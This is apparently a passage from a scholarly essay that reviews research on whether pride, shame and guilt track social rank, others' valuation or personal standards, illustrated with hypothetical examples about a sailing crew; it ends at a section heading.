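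Sznycer and colleagues tested how accurately pride estimates the value other people place on a trait. They used 25 short descriptions, such as being trustworthy, having many unique skills and being physically attractive, and had 1,348 participants in 16 countries after exclusions. In each country, some participants rated how positively they would view someone of their own age and sex who fitted each description, and others rated how proud they would be if it fitted them. Because different people gave the two sets of ratings, nobody could adjust one to match the other. The correlation between the average pride and valuation ratings for the descriptions ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 across the countries, with a mean of 0.82. Cohen, Chun and Sznycer later replicated the result in *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?* (2020).

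Pride also correlated with valuations in other countries, at 0.75 on average, because people in different countries mostly value the same things. A further study of 266 people included descriptions that the researchers expected Americans and Indians to value differently. When the two countries' valuations diverged, pride no longer correlated with the foreign audience's valuations.

However, the match with valuation may not be specific to pride. In a follow-up with 361 people, pride correlated with valuation at 0.81 in the United States and 0.77 in India, but happiness correlated with it nearly as strongly, at 0.72 and 0.76. When Sznycer and colleagues considered several emotions together, pride was clearly a better predictor than happiness in the United States. In India the two were about equal, with standardised coefficients of 0.59 for pride and 0.57 for happiness.

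In *How pride works*, Sznycer and Cohen (2021) asked 243 Americans and 167 Indians about the same 25 descriptions of traits. Separate groups rated how proud they would be of each trait and how willing they would be to tell others about it, demand better treatment, invest in keeping it and take on new challenges. All five ratings were higher for more valued traits in the United States (correlations from 0.55 to 0.87), as were four of the five in India (0.61 to 0.74).

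People respond to a valued trait with actions that would make others value them, and excitement alone can't explain this. If pride only excited people, it would make them readier to do anything, including *destroy* evidence that they had the trait. Sznycer and Cohen asked another group how willing they would be to do that. In the United States, people were less willing to destroy evidence of more valued traits, with a correlation of −0.71. In India, their willingness was unrelated to how valued the trait was.

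Demanding better treatment was the exception in India, where it correlated with valuation at only 0.31, too weakly to rule out chance. The Indian participants who rated this response didn't agree with one another about which traits justified such a demand, so their average ratings are not very informative. A reliable failure would have been interesting, because this response is the closest to claiming a higher place in the group.

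### Being valued more without outranking anyone

The valuation studies don't show that pride tracks rank. When Sznycer and colleagues say that others value someone, they mean that others give weight to that person's welfare in their decisions. Suppose Ines helps Jon whenever

*w* × *b* > *c*,

where *b* is the benefit to Jon, *c* is the cost to Ines, and *w* is the weight she gives to his welfare. If *w* is 0.5, she will give up an hour's sleep only if it saves him more than two hours. Now suppose that a hard passage brings the crew together and every member's *w* for every other rises to 0.8. Ines will now give up the hour if it saves Jon more than an hour and a quarter. Everyone aboard is more valued than before, and nobody has risen above anyone else.

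Sznycer and colleagues' descriptions also couldn't show whether people cared about rank, because most gave no information about anyone else. A woman who imagines being trustworthy may assume that other people are less so, or she may not think about them at all. Researchers could separate these possibilities by telling half the participants that everyone in their group has the same trait. They would also have to ask the audience again how much it values the trait, since a group may value a skill less when everyone has it. If pride fell further than the audience's valuation, that would suggest that people wanted to stand out.

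One of the original descriptions asks people to imagine knocking an opponent out in a public fight after completely dominating him. In several countries its ratings were unusually low. Leaving it out reduced the average correlation between pride and valuation from 0.82 to 0.77, which suggests that people neither admired such a victory much nor expected to be very proud of it. If pride were only about standing above others, a total victory in front of a crowd should have received some of the highest ratings. But this is a single description, and participants may have been reluctant to admit that they would enjoy it.

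Durkee and colleagues found a slightly closer match between pride and status, with an average correlation of 0.90. They suggest that pride may be more sensitive to status than to other kinds of social value. But the two averages aren't comparable, because Sznycer and colleagues' descriptions were all meant to be positive, whereas Durkee and colleagues also included shameful acts and traits, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation. A fair comparison would have people rate the same items for status and for general value.

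Pride's evolutionary history is another reason to connect it with rank. Sznycer and colleagues themselves think that human pride developed from older systems for dominance and submission. Chimpanzees raise their arms and make themselves look larger before and after fights, much as proud people do. According to Tracy and colleagues, people also automatically associate the human display with high status, even in a Fijian village where custom discourages showing off. Pride therefore probably once advertised rank, and perhaps still does. But an emotion can keep an old display while coming to respond to new things, as when people feel proud of being trustworthy, which has little to do with winning fights.

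### Doing better than before and doing better than others

Researchers who study achievement distinguish mastery goals, such as learning a skill or improving on one's past performance, from performance goals, such as doing better than other people. Comparing one's results with earlier ones is a temporal comparison, while comparing them with other people's is a social comparison.

The same performance can give someone grounds for pride in mastery but not for comparative pride, or the reverse. Suppose Jon used to take six minutes to shorten the mainsail, while everyone else took seven. After a month's practice he takes four minutes, but the others now take three. He has improved by a third and gone from fastest to slowest, so any pride he feels in his new time must be pride in mastery. If instead he had slowed to eight minutes and the others to nine, he would still be the fastest, and any pride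 he felt would be comparative.

Some evidence suggests that pride follows people's own progress. Tracy and colleagues describe a study in which long-distance runners who had less success in their training over a month felt less proud and were more likely to say they would train differently the following month. Similarly, psychology students who did badly on an exam and felt little pride planned to change how they studied, and these plans predicted better grades on the next exam. The effect didn't depend only on their earlier scores, so low pride itself seems to have motivated them, in addition to knowing that they had done badly.

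A concern with mastery could explain both findings without a concern with rank, but they don't rule one out. Runners often train together and students often know how their friends did, so a better month or a higher mark may also have raised their rank. To set improvement against rank, as in Jon's case, researchers would need to give people accurate feedback about their own progress while separately varying how well everyone else appeared to have done. They would also have to make clear how difficult the task was, so that nobody needed the others' results to judge their own. Difficulty affects pride even in three-year-olds, who show little pride after an easy success.

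Comparative pride may also depend on having an audience. Tracy and colleagues cite research in which hubristic pride, but not authentic pride, led people to seek attention-grabbing products. The effect appeared only for products used in public. Someone who wanted only to feel superior could enjoy such products in private, so these people apparently wanted others to notice, as they would if they were seeking esteem or status.

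### Private standards and imagined audiences

A defender of the valuation theory can object that private standards are other people's standards, absorbed in childhood. Tracy and colleagues describe how this could happen. Children first feel proud when their parents praise them, then when teachers and peers do, and eventually without anyone's praise. Sznycer and colleagues would also expect Jon to feel proud while keeping watch alone, because if pride helps people choose what to do, they must feel it before anyone can react. On this view, Jon's pride is a prediction of praise, even though he will never receive any.

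The history of a standard doesn't settle what someone now cares about, though. A violinist may have first practised because her father praised her, and now care about playing well for its own sake. The surveys can't settle it either. Participants who rated their pride came from the same countries as those who rated how much they valued each trait, so the two groups probably shared most of their standards. A woman who judged herself entirely by her own standards would give much the same ratings as one who was predicting what others would think. The results for foreign audiences have the same problem, because she shares her standards with the people she grew up among.

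People whose standards differ from their neighbours' would provide a better test. But a defender of the theory can always suggest another audience, such as a dead teacher or an admired composer. If any audience that agrees with the person counts, the theory predicts nothing. To test it, researchers would have to specify the audience in advance and then change its opinion. If the violinist stayed just as proud long after learning that the teacher she most admires disliked her playing, her standard would have become her own.

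Even if the objection is correct, it makes pride depend on approval, not on rank. The violinist can imagine her father being pleased with her without imagining that he is disappointed in her sister. Some people may imagine a more competitive audience, especially if their parents praised only the child who came top of the class. They might then feel proud only of coming first, even when they are alone. But they would have learned this from how others praised them, so it would not be evidence of an inborn status drive.

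## Shame as a response to lost rank, lost value or personal failure

Suppose Jon drops the boat's only winch handle overboard and feels ashamed. He may feel that he now ranks below the rest of the crew, or he may expect them to think less of him and treat him worse. He may also take the accident as proof that he is careless. A different theory of shame emphasizes each possibility, and only the first theory makes shame depend on rank.

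The psychologist Paul Gilbert and the anthropologist Daniel Fessler hold *rank theories*, which trace shame to the way subordinate animals appease stronger ones. Gilbert found that students and depressed patients who are prone to shame tend to see themselves as low in status and to behave submissively, according to *The evolution of shame and its display* (Landers and Sznycer, 2022). This fits a rank theory, but people who think others look down on them have lost regard as well as rank, and either loss could cause their shame.

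In *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures*, Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues (2016) defend the *information threat theory*, the counterpart of their valuation theory of pride. According to this theory, shame guards against being devalued by others. Jon's shame reflects an estimate of how much less the crew would care about his welfare if they knew about the handle. Before people act, this estimate deters them from acts that would lose them more in goodwill than they would gain. Afterwards, shame prompts them to hide what they did or, if others already know, to apologise and make themselves useful.

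June Tangney, Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins hold *attributional theories*, in which shame is a negative judgement of the whole self. As *The true trigger of shame* (Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues, 2018) describes these theories, which it rejects, people feel shame only when something clashes with who they are or want to be and they blame it on a lasting, general fault in themselves. A student who failed an exam would feel ashamed if she decided that she was stupid, but guilty if she decided that she hadn't studied enough. Tangney and her coauthors also argue that shame makes people worry about others' opinions, not the other way round.

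The theories differ on what would relieve Jon's shame. If everyone else aboard made an equally expensive mistake that afternoon, he would no longer rank below them, although the crew might be just as annoyed with him. If he were sure nobody would ever find out, he would not need to guard against being devalued. And if he discovered that a faulty clip had released the handle, he would have no reason to think himself careless, even if the crew still blamed him.

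### From submission to conformity

Fessler traces shame back to animals that live in rank orders. *Through a Glass, Darwinian* describes how a subordinate that meets a higher-ranking animal looks away and lowers its head and body, which turns off the other's aggression. Ashamed people also look away, hang their heads and slump. Fessler proposes that our ancestors had an unpleasant feeling that went with this display, which made them give way when they couldn't win and gave them a reason to avoid low rank. To have this feeling, an animal only had to recognise that another was stronger, without knowing any rules or guessing what others thought of it.

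Later, humans came to depend on cooperation under shared rules. A person who broke the rules could lose partners as well as fights, so it became useful to appease the group after a breach, and even more useful to avoid one. In Fessler's account, natural selection gave the old feeling a new trigger, the awareness that others know one has broken a norm. This trigger requires more thought, because the person has to know the rule, recognise the breach and realise that others have noticed. The display hardly changed, but people now aim it at a disapproving audience. *Appeasement in human emotion, social practice, and personality* (1997) likewise treats shame and embarrassment as ways of placating others after a transgression. Fessler thinks the older trigger still works alongside the newer one.

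His fieldwork supports this last point. In *Shame in Two Cultures* (2004), Fessler studied episodes of shame in Bengkulu, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, and in California, and asked people in both places for words similar in meaning to "shame". Californians' accounts of shame often resembled guilt, whereas those from Bengkulu did not, and the synonyms showed the same difference (summarised in Kollareth, Fernandez-Dols and Russell 2018). People in Bengkulu could also feel *malu* (shame) merely from being in the presence of someone of much higher rank, without having broken any rule. We would expect this if the older trigger had survived and Californians seldom recognised or talked about it.

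But *malu* also covers shyness and embarrassment, so the word may group several feelings. A villager who feels *malu* in front of an official may also expect the official to look down on him, in which case he is worried about devaluation. And a comparison of two living cultures can't show which trigger evolved first. The evidence for that comes mainly from the shame display of hanging one's head and keeping quiet. Landers and Sznycer suggest that this display could have evolved partly as camouflage, because it makes a culprit harder to notice and identify. They present the idea as untested, and it could be true even if the display also appeases people.

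As with pride, an origin in rank wouldn't show that shame still depends on rank. Two of the bones in the human middle ear evolved from the jawbones of distant ancestors, but hearing doesn't depend on chewing. Speech, however, uses a system that evolved for breathing, and people still can't talk while holding their breath.

Fessler's account implies that people can be ashamed of breaking a norm without losing rank to anyone around them. If all five of the crew leave rubbish on a beach and a walker sees them, they may all feel ashamed, although none of them has lost rank to another. So his history gives little support to the content claim, that shame is about rank. It gives more support to the mechanism claim, because a feeling with two triggers may still rely on one circuit. If it does, a person who could no longer feel inferior to powerful people might also be unable to feel ashamed of breaking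 a rule.

Findings on whether rank still influences shame are mixed. Landers and Sznycer describe a 1972 experiment in which Howard Garland and Bert Brown paid teenage girls more the longer they sang. Girls who thought they sang badly kept going longer for an audience of "poor singers" than for one of "excellent singers". This may show that people feel more shame before their superiors, but excellent singers are also better judges of singing. In *The Shame System Operates With High Precision*, Leroux, Hétu and Sznycer (2023) cite a finding that people felt more shame at accidentally harming a likeable employee than at doing the same harm to a tyrannical boss. If shame were mainly submission to the powerful, harming the boss should have caused more of it, though people may also think that a tyrant deserves some harm.

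Shame also seems to depend on how easily people can make new friends. Sznycer and others compared East Asian and Western participants in 2012 and found that the difference in their shame was partly due to East Asians' perception that new relationships are harder to form. The information threat theory predicts this, because goodwill matters more to people who can't easily replace it. A rank theory gives no obvious reason to expect it.

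### Shame in people who have done nothing wrong

If shame is a judgement of oneself, people who know they are innocent shouldn't feel it. Robertson and colleagues tested this by asking American adults to imagine being a waiter in a bar where five waiters share their tips. The waiter needs change, so he puts a $50 bill into the tip box and takes out $50 in smaller bills. Some participants read that nobody else was there. Others read that two coworkers walked in as he was taking the money out, and either might have seen him do it or stared straight at him. In both of these versions, the coworkers hadn't seen him put the $50 in.

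The waiter did the same innocent thing each time, but participants expected to feel more shame when the coworkers were more likely to suspect theft. Among the 160 people in the comparison, that likelihood accounted for about 10% of the variation in shame and 22% of the variation in a broader measure that included wanting to leave and avoid eye contact.

In the second experiment, fifty-seven female students got to know each other in groups of four to six, then went to separate cubicles and earned tokens worth two cents each. They could keep their tokens or give them to the group, in which case the experimenters multiplied them and shared them out equally. On average they gave 67%. The experimenters then used a computer to tell each student, falsely, that all the others had given everything. They also told a randomly chosen half that nobody wanted to keep working with them, and showed them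 comments such as "I don't like being with people who won't help." They told the rest that everyone wanted to keep working with them.

The excluded students felt more ashamed (a correlation of 0.37). How much students had given made no detectable difference to their shame, even though the less generous ones had just learned that everyone else gave all they had. Robertson and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that those students may have thought their contributions were fair. Exclusion had a similar effect (0.33) on students who had given everything, but there were only 25 of them and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

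A defender of attributional theories can answer the second experiment. A student whom the whole group rejects after meeting her may well conclude that there is something wrong with her, however many tokens she gave, and this judgement of her whole self could cause the shame. The waiter's shame is harder to explain this way, because he knows that his coworkers are mistaken. But participants only imagined the bar, and some may have reported what they thought people usually feel when they look guilty.

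Neither experiment separates devaluation from a loss of rank, since a student whom everyone rejects loses the others' regard and also falls below them. If the computer instead told all five members of a group that none of them wanted to work with any of the others, each would lose the others' regard without falling below them. A rank theory would predict much less shame in this case than in the experiments, whereas the information threat theory would predict about as much.

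### Shame and disapproval across cultures

Much of the evidence for the information threat theory comes from surveys built like the valuation studies of pride, except that one group of participants rated disapproval and the other rated shame. Sznycer and colleagues used 29 descriptions, such as not being generous or having poor table manners. In *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018) used a shorter version in 15 small communities, including herders in Mongolia, farmers in Morocco and Shuar forager-gardeners in Ecuador.

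Cohen and colleagues repeated the pride and shame studies with students in Hawaii. They preregistered their hypotheses and analyses, and the two researchers who collected and analysed the data had not worked on the original studies. Pride correlated with valuation at 0.90. The table gives the results for shame, alongside those of the earlier and later studies.

| Study | Participants | Scenarios | Correlation between shame and local devaluation |
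|---|---|---|---|
| Sznycer and colleagues (2016) | 118 in the United States | 29 | 0.69 |
| | 155 in India | 29 | 0.79 |
| | 165 in Israel | 24 | 0.67 |
| Sznycer and colleagues (2018) | 899 in 15 communities | 12 | 0.84 on average (0.69 to 0.94) |
| Cohen and colleagues (2020) | 81 in Hawaii | 29 | 0.73 |
| Leroux and colleagues (2023) | 76 in the United States | 75 | 0.95 |
| | 62 in India | 75 | 0.80 |

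These correlations are calculated across scenarios, not across people. The researchers average all the shame ratings and all the devaluation ratings for each scenario, so each scenario is one data point. In Hawaii, stealing from a neighbour's shop scored 6.33 for shame and 5.97 for devaluation, burning a family meal scored 4.26 and 2.18, and not knowing how to load a gun scored 1.93 and 1.51. A high correlation means that, on average, people expect more shame over things that others view more negatively. It doesn't show that people who care more about others' opinions feel more shame, and it is little help in predicting how ashamed a particular person would be.

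Averages can hide a great deal of disagreement. Let *R* be the reliability of an average taken over *k* people, where 1 means that another sample of the same size would produce identical averages. The agreement between two individuals is then

*a* = *R*/(*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*).

In Leroux and colleagues' Indian sample, 26 people rated shame and *R* was 0.69, so *a* was only about 0.08. Two Indian participants chosen at random would hardly have agreed about how shameful the scenarios were, yet the average ratings correlated with devaluation at 0.80. Agreement was higher in the 2016 American sample, where 59 people rated shame and *R* was 0.97, so *a* was about 0.35.

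Leroux and colleagues placed 25 actions in three settings each, because any list running from burnt dinners to adultery would produce a high correlation between shame and devaluation, even if people could only tell trivial faults from terrible ones. Yelling, for instance, is appropriate at a rock concert, mildly disgraceful on the metro and disgraceful in a library. Within the appropriate, mildly disgraceful and disgraceful sets, the correlations were 0.57, 0.84 and 0.88 in the United States, and 0.46, 0.69 and 0.77 in India. So average shame follows fairly small differences in disapproval.

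The match also seems more specific to shame than the corresponding match is to pride. In a follow-up to the 2016 study, shame correlated with devaluation at 0.79 in the United States and 0.82 in India. The correlations were 0.37 and 0.57 for anxiety, and 0.23 and 0.36 for sadness. When the researchers considered all three emotions together, only shame still predicted devaluation. They left out guilt and embarrassment because people might treat those words as synonyms for shame.

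Shame ratings in each of the 15 communities also correlated with the devaluation ratings in the other 14, at 0.69 on average. Distance, language and religion did not explain how similar two communities' ratings were, so it is unlikely that the communities picked up the pattern from one another. These results are weaker evidence that they all have the same emotion, because each survey relied on a local word for shame. Kollareth and colleagues note evidence that the Spanish and Malayalam words may lack the moral sense of the English one.

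Like the pride surveys, these studies weren't designed to distinguish value from rank, and Sznycer and colleagues accept that they can't decide between evolutionary theories. But some individual scenarios are informative. If shame were about low rank, people should be very ashamed of coming from a poor family with low status and no connections. In Hawaii this came 26th out of 29 for shame. Losing a public fight came seventh for shame but also eighth for devaluation, so it doesn't favour a rank theory over a value theory.

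A few scenarios fit the information threat theory badly. The students expected a lot of shame if everyone discovered that their spouse had been unfaithful to them, a scenario that ranked joint eighth for shame but only 21st for devaluation. Permanent disfigurement in an accident ranked 13th for shame and near the bottom for devaluation. The wording may explain this, since the question was about how negatively people would view someone. People may think no worse of an injured man but still be less likely to choose him as a partner, which would be devaluation in the theory's sense.

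### Whether shame follows one's own values

Leroux and colleagues acknowledge that the shame surveys, like the pride surveys, can't separate other people's standards from the participants' own. The results therefore don't rule out attributional theories. Cohen and colleagues note that few students have been disfigured in an accident, so participants may have imagined it by asking themselves how they would view someone else in that position. If so, their shame ratings would measure how much they would devalue that person.

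In *Shame's Guilt Disproved*, the philosophers Deonna and Teroni argue that shame always depends on the ashamed person's own values, even when it seems to come entirely from outside. They accept that people can feel shame at the contempt of others whose standards they reject. But contempt can just as easily make people angry, so it doesn't explain the shame by itself. In their view, contempt causes shame only when it threatens something the victim values, such as belonging, good standing in a group, the ability to do what others expect, or treatment as a free and autonomous person.

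The theories disagree about someone who doesn't regret what she did. Suppose Olga tells the coastguard that the crew has been dumping oil at sea. The others stop talking to her at dinner, but she would do it again. Attributional theories predict no shame, because she has acted like the person she wants to be. The information threat theory predicts shame, because the crew now values her less. Deonna and Teroni's answer would depend on what she wants from the crew. If she longs for their company, their silence may shame her even though she thinks they are wrong. If she doesn't care about them, she will probably just be angry.

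No study has followed a real person in Olga's position, but the imaginary waiter's is much the same. He is ashamed although he has nothing to regret, which counts against the view that shame has nothing to do with other people's opinions. It doesn't count against Deonna and Teroni, who can say that he values his coworkers' trust. Deonna and Teroni would often make the same predictions as Sznycer and colleagues. For example, if Olga were flying home the next morning to a life that had nothing to do with sailing, both would expect her to feel less shame, because she would no longer want or need anything from the crew.

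Deonna and Teroni differ from Sznycer and colleagues over failures that nobody condemns. Deonna and Teroni mention people who are ashamed of having been ungenerous towards a friend, or of doing something they find unworthy when everyone else would praise it. They say that such people often can't name anyone whose disapproval they are imagining. Sznycer and colleagues could call some of these cases guilt, or suggest that the emotion reflects an estimate of what would happen if people who would disapprove found out.

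Gausel, Leach and colleagues (2012) provide some evidence for the philosophers' side. In two studies of people whose group had behaved immorally, shame was most closely related to seeing a moral defect in the group, whereas worry about others' condemnation was most closely related to feeling rejected. Some of the "shame" in Robertson and colleagues' exclusion experiment may therefore have been a feeling of rejection that the students had no better word for. However, people may feel differently about their country's wrongs than about their own.

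Deonna and Teroni's theory is hard to refute. Nearly everyone values belonging, good standing or autonomy, so a philosopher can always find a threatened value after someone has felt ashamed. To test the theory properly, researchers would first have to find out what people value, and then threaten one thing at a time.

Sam would be a good test subject. He wants the crew's company but has never wanted their deference. If Deonna and Teroni are right, he should be untroubled when the others laugh at his views on the course, and ashamed when he learns they don't want him along next year. If a rank theory is right, the laughter should shame him too, because it reminds him that he ranks below them.

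## Guilt over harm done to others

Guilt is an unpleasant feeling about harm or wrongdoing for which one holds oneself responsible. It typically moves people to repair the damage, apologise or confess. For example, Ines spends two weeks of evenings drawing a chart of a bay, and Jon spills tea over it while she sleeps. In the morning she assumes that a leaking hatch ruined it, and nobody suspects him. He keeps thinking about her wasted evenings, and he wants to redraw the chart or own up.

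Jon may also feel ashamed when he imagines the crew finding out. He could protect his reputation by staying silent, but that would leave Ines without her chart, and confessing to relieve his guilt would expose him to the disapproval he dreads. He could also feel shame without guilt. If the crew wrongly blamed him for a spill that Sam caused, he might feel ashamed, like the innocent waiter in Robertson and Sznycer's experiment, but he wouldn't feel guilty because he had done no harm.

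If Jon's guilt is about Ines's loss, it doesn't require him to care about his rank or what anyone thinks of him. That makes guilt the self-conscious emotion most likely to exist in someone without a status drive.

### A bad act, a bad self and a harmful one

On Tangney's attributional theory, people feel guilty about a bad act but ashamed of being a bad person. *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* (Miceli and Castelfranchi, 2018) replies that people can feel guilty about being selfish, as long as they believe they could change, and can feel ashamed of a single defect. It also criticises the Test of Self-Conscious Affect, the questionnaire behind much of the evidence. The test's shame items mostly describe condemning one's whole self and withdrawing, while its guilt items describe regretting a particular act and making amends. Studies that use the test can hardly confirm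 Tangney's distinction, because the scoring already assumes that distinction.

Miceli and Castelfranchi propose that shame is a judgement that one is inadequate, and guilt a judgement that one is harmful and responsible for the harm. A knife can be bad in similar ways, either too blunt to cut bread or sharp enough to injure someone. To feel responsible, a person must believe that they caused the harm and that they either intended it or could have prevented it. So people can be ashamed of a disability, but they can feel guilty about it only if they think they should have done something to change it.

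Judgements of inadequacy easily turn into comparisons. In *A cognitive model of moral and nonmoral self-criticism*, Zaccari and Mancini (2026) describe a person who feels like a failure because her grade falls below her own standards, or because a colleague got a higher one. Harm leaves less room for comparison, since Ines's chart is just as wet even if Viktor has ruined three others.

People can even feel guilty for being better off than others. According to Miceli and Castelfranchi, people who receive more than they deserve tend to feel guilty if someone else loses by it, and survivors of disasters often feel guilty for being alive. If people cared only about rank, they would welcome an undeserved advantage. Most people probably have mixed feelings about one, but their guilt can't come from the wish to be ahead.

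Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton (1995), in *Personal Narratives About Guilt*, found a similar concern for particular people in first-person accounts of wrongdoing. Guilt was associated with neglecting, letting down or acting selfishly towards valued partners in close relationships. People who felt guilty were more likely to apologise, confess and change their behaviour. According to the three psychologists' interpersonal theory, set out a year earlier, guilt strengthens relationships in which people expect to care for each other, transfers some of the victim's distress to the culprit, and helps less powerful partners get their way. Sam can't give Viktor orders, but he may get an extra night's sleep by making Viktor feel guilty about missing watches. In rank theories of shame, by contrast, the weaker party gives way.

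### Too little weight on someone's welfare

Sznycer, in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, explains guilt as a correction to *w*, the weight that one person gives to another's welfare. Under the rule from Sznycer's theory of pride, Jon will redraw the chart if *w* times the hours it saves Ines exceeds the hours it takes him. Suppose the work would take him three hours and save her eight. If *w* is 0.25, her eight hours count as only two of his, so he leaves the chart alone. Guilt may raise *w* to 0.5, so that her hours count as four and he redraws it. Or guilt may lead him to realise that she would need sixteen hours, because she would have to measure the depths again, and he then redraws it even if *w* stays at 0.25. Shame instead concerns the weight that others give to Jon's welfare.

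Sznycer argues that natural selection favoured guilt because people's own prospects depend on the welfare of their relatives and friends. So someone who undervalues a relative or friend loses out, whether or not the other person notices. The theory therefore predicts guilt towards victims who suspect nothing, towards infants who can't defend themselves, and when nobody else could find out.

This account also predicts when guilt will be weak or absent. Sznycer cites evidence that guilt follows accidental harm more than deliberate harm. He suggests that deliberate harm may reflect how little the culprit values the victim, in which case there is no mistake for guilt to correct. Guilt and shame can lead to different conduct even towards a valued partner. Someone who would feel both about an affair might stay faithful, whereas someone who would feel only shame might have the affair and hide it.

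### Experiments that set guilt against shame

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied harm and responsibility separately in *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*. Each of 42 participants lay in a brain scanner and believed they were one of four people estimating numbers of dots. If anyone made a mistake, a stranger supposedly received an electric shock at one of four strengths, which set the level of harm. Participants bore the most responsibility when they alone had made a mistake, and the least when all four had. After each mistake they decided how many tokens to give the victim, and after the game they rated how guilty and ashamed they had felt.

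Harm affected guilt more than shame, with regression coefficients of 0.74 and 0.23. Responsibility affected shame more than guilt, at 0.93 and 0.57. Guilt also had about twice as much effect on compensation (0.22 against 0.10), although participants felt the two emotions equally strongly on average. The number of tokens they gave, *D*, fitted best with

*D* = *κH*/*W* + *η*,

where *H* is the level of harm, *W* is the number of people who made a mistake, *κ* is how strongly a participant responds to their share of the harm, and *η* is an amount they would give anyway. The strongest shock counts as 4 for someone who erred alone, but as only 1 for someone who erred along with the other three.

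The effect of responsibility on shame seems to contradict Miceli and Castelfranchi's claim that shame isn't concerned with responsibility. But a participant who alone made a mistake was also the worst of the four at counting dots, so the extra shame could have come from feeling inadequate or from ranking last. Researchers could separate these explanations by having each player's mistakes shock a different victim. The other players' mistakes would then no longer reduce a participant's share of the harm, so they should stop affecting guilt. Participants could still compare themselves with the others, so if shame depends on that comparison, it should still be lower when everyone makes mistakes.

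Landers, Sznycer and Durkee (2024), in *Are self-conscious emotions about the self?*, tested the attributional theory against Sznycer's evolutionary theory with 853 people online in the United States and India. In both theories, guilt leads to amends and shame to evasion. They differ on whether guilt comes from blaming oneself for a controllable failure, as in the attributional theory, or from harming someone one values, as in the evolutionary theory. The results favoured the evolutionary theory in both countries.

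A 2002 experiment by Smith and colleagues found that exposing people's misdeeds to others' disapproval increased shame more than guilt. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues repeated it in 2023 in *Revisiting the Role of Public Exposure and Moral Beliefs*. They report in their *Reply to PCIRR-S2 decision letter* that, with a larger and more diverse sample, exposure affected the two emotions similarly. This undermines the common idea that shame is public and guilt private, but it doesn't show that guilt needs an audience. An audience may just intensify guilt that would exist anyway, since Sznycer cites research in which people felt guilty, but not reliably ashamed, about wrongs that nobody else knew of.

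An American who reports shame over a secret wrong may mean something close to guilt. *Guilt, shame, and embarrassment* reports a study in which 163 Americans and Italians rated what the characters in short stories would feel. The Americans expected as much shame in the stories written to evoke guilt as in those written to evoke shame. The Italians separated *vergogna* (shame) from *colpa* (guilt) more clearly.

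Sznycer describes experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Inducing shame made selfish people cooperate more when they moved second, since betraying a partner who had already cooperated would have looked plainly selfish. It had no such effect when both players moved at once and a betrayal could be attributed to fear of being betrayed. The partner loses the same amount in both versions, so concern for that loss should have made people cooperate in both.

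People's honesty also depends on who the victim would be. In *Deontological Guilt Differentially Affects Moral Behaviour*, Panasiti, Mancini and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier experiments with a card game in which people could lie to an opponent for money. People told fewer self-serving lies to opponents who were poor or who had good intentions. If guilt were a form of submission, they should have been most honest with powerful opponents. However, compassion could explain the result without guilt, because people may want to spare a poor opponent a loss whether or not they would cause it.

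In *Pain(less) cleansing*, Bocian and Baryla (2020) asked 60 people to recall feeling guilty or ashamed, then showed them a minute of film in which someone struggles to get a needle into a patient's vein. Guilt fell afterwards, but shame did not. In an earlier study of 156 people, films of a bungee jump and of a grazing gnu left guilt unchanged. The samples were small, and it isn't clear why watching a stranger's pain should relieve guilt, since it repairs nothing. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that guilt is just a milder word for shame.

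### Guilt without a victim

Theories based on harm don't explain some kinds of guilt. Mancini and Gangemi (2021), in *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings*, distinguish *altruistic guilt*, which people feel when they have harmed or failed an innocent person, from *deontological guilt*, which they feel when they have broken one of their own moral rules. A man who keeps a wallet he found in the street may feel guilty about the owner's trouble, about having stolen, or both. In a well-known story, an adult brother and sister secretly sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. Most people still judge this wrong, and Mancini and Gangemi suppose that most would feel guilty in the siblings' place.

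The two kinds of guilt also affect decisions differently. In one version of the trolley dilemma, people can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person but saving five. Mancini and Gangemi report that inducing altruistic guilt made people favour pulling the lever, while inducing deontological guilt made them favour leaving it alone. People who imagined standing near the five were more likely to pull it, and those who imagined a judge or police officer beside them were less likely to.

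This effect of authority suggests that deontological guilt may depend on a sense of hierarchy. *Guilt Feelings in Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* describes a questionnaire that includes the fear of having outraged an authority in one form of guilt and has an item about guilt over failing to respect authority figures. Someone who feels this guilt need not want to rise in rank, but he does place some people above himself. People can also feel guilty about breaking rules that involve no authority, as when a woman has broken a promise to a friend who has since died.

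Panasiti and colleagues compared altruistic and deontological guilt in their card game, with 20 people who had obsessive-compulsive disorder and 20 who didn't. In the altruistic condition, players saw a sad face, and choices that cost the opponent money brought up the message "You made the other person lose, poor person!" Both groups told fewer self-serving lies than in a neutral condition, and more lies that benefited the opponent. In the deontological condition, the face was angry and disgusted, and the message after a lie was "You lied, how could you!?" The more deontological guilt the faces made people without the disorder feel, the fewer self-serving lies they told, while people with the disorder told more such lies as their guilt increased. The researchers suggest that people with the disorder may take their guilt as proof of bad character and then act accordingly. But an angry, disgusted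 face also shows that someone else disapproves, so the condition may have induced shame or fear as well as guilt over breaking a rule.

### Whether guilt is really about reputation

A sceptic can say that guilt protects people's standing. A wrongdoer who wants to apologise makes a better impression than one who feels nothing, and a repaired friendship is worth having. *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective* argues that guilt is more likely to produce moral behaviour when the culprit will meet the victim again and the victim can return valuable favours. On this account, Jon would be quicker to redraw a chart for Ines, his navigator, than for a stranger on a passing boat. Sznycer would expect this too, since Ines is worth more to Jon, but he would also expect guilt towards an infant who cannot return favours.

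If guilt had evolved to improve reputations, we might expect people to display it, as they do shame and pride. According to *Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride*, researchers have yet to find an expression of guilt that observers reliably recognise. This counts a little against the sceptic, though people can make their guilt known by confessing. Secret repairs would be better evidence. If Jon redrew the chart overnight and left it unsigned, he would help Ines without improving anyone's opinion of him. Zhu and colleagues' participants knew that the experimenters could see how much they gave, so their generosity doesn't rule out a concern for reputation. Even if that concern fully explained their generosity, they would only have wanted others to think well of them, which doesn't require outranking anyone.

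### Living with guilt but no shame

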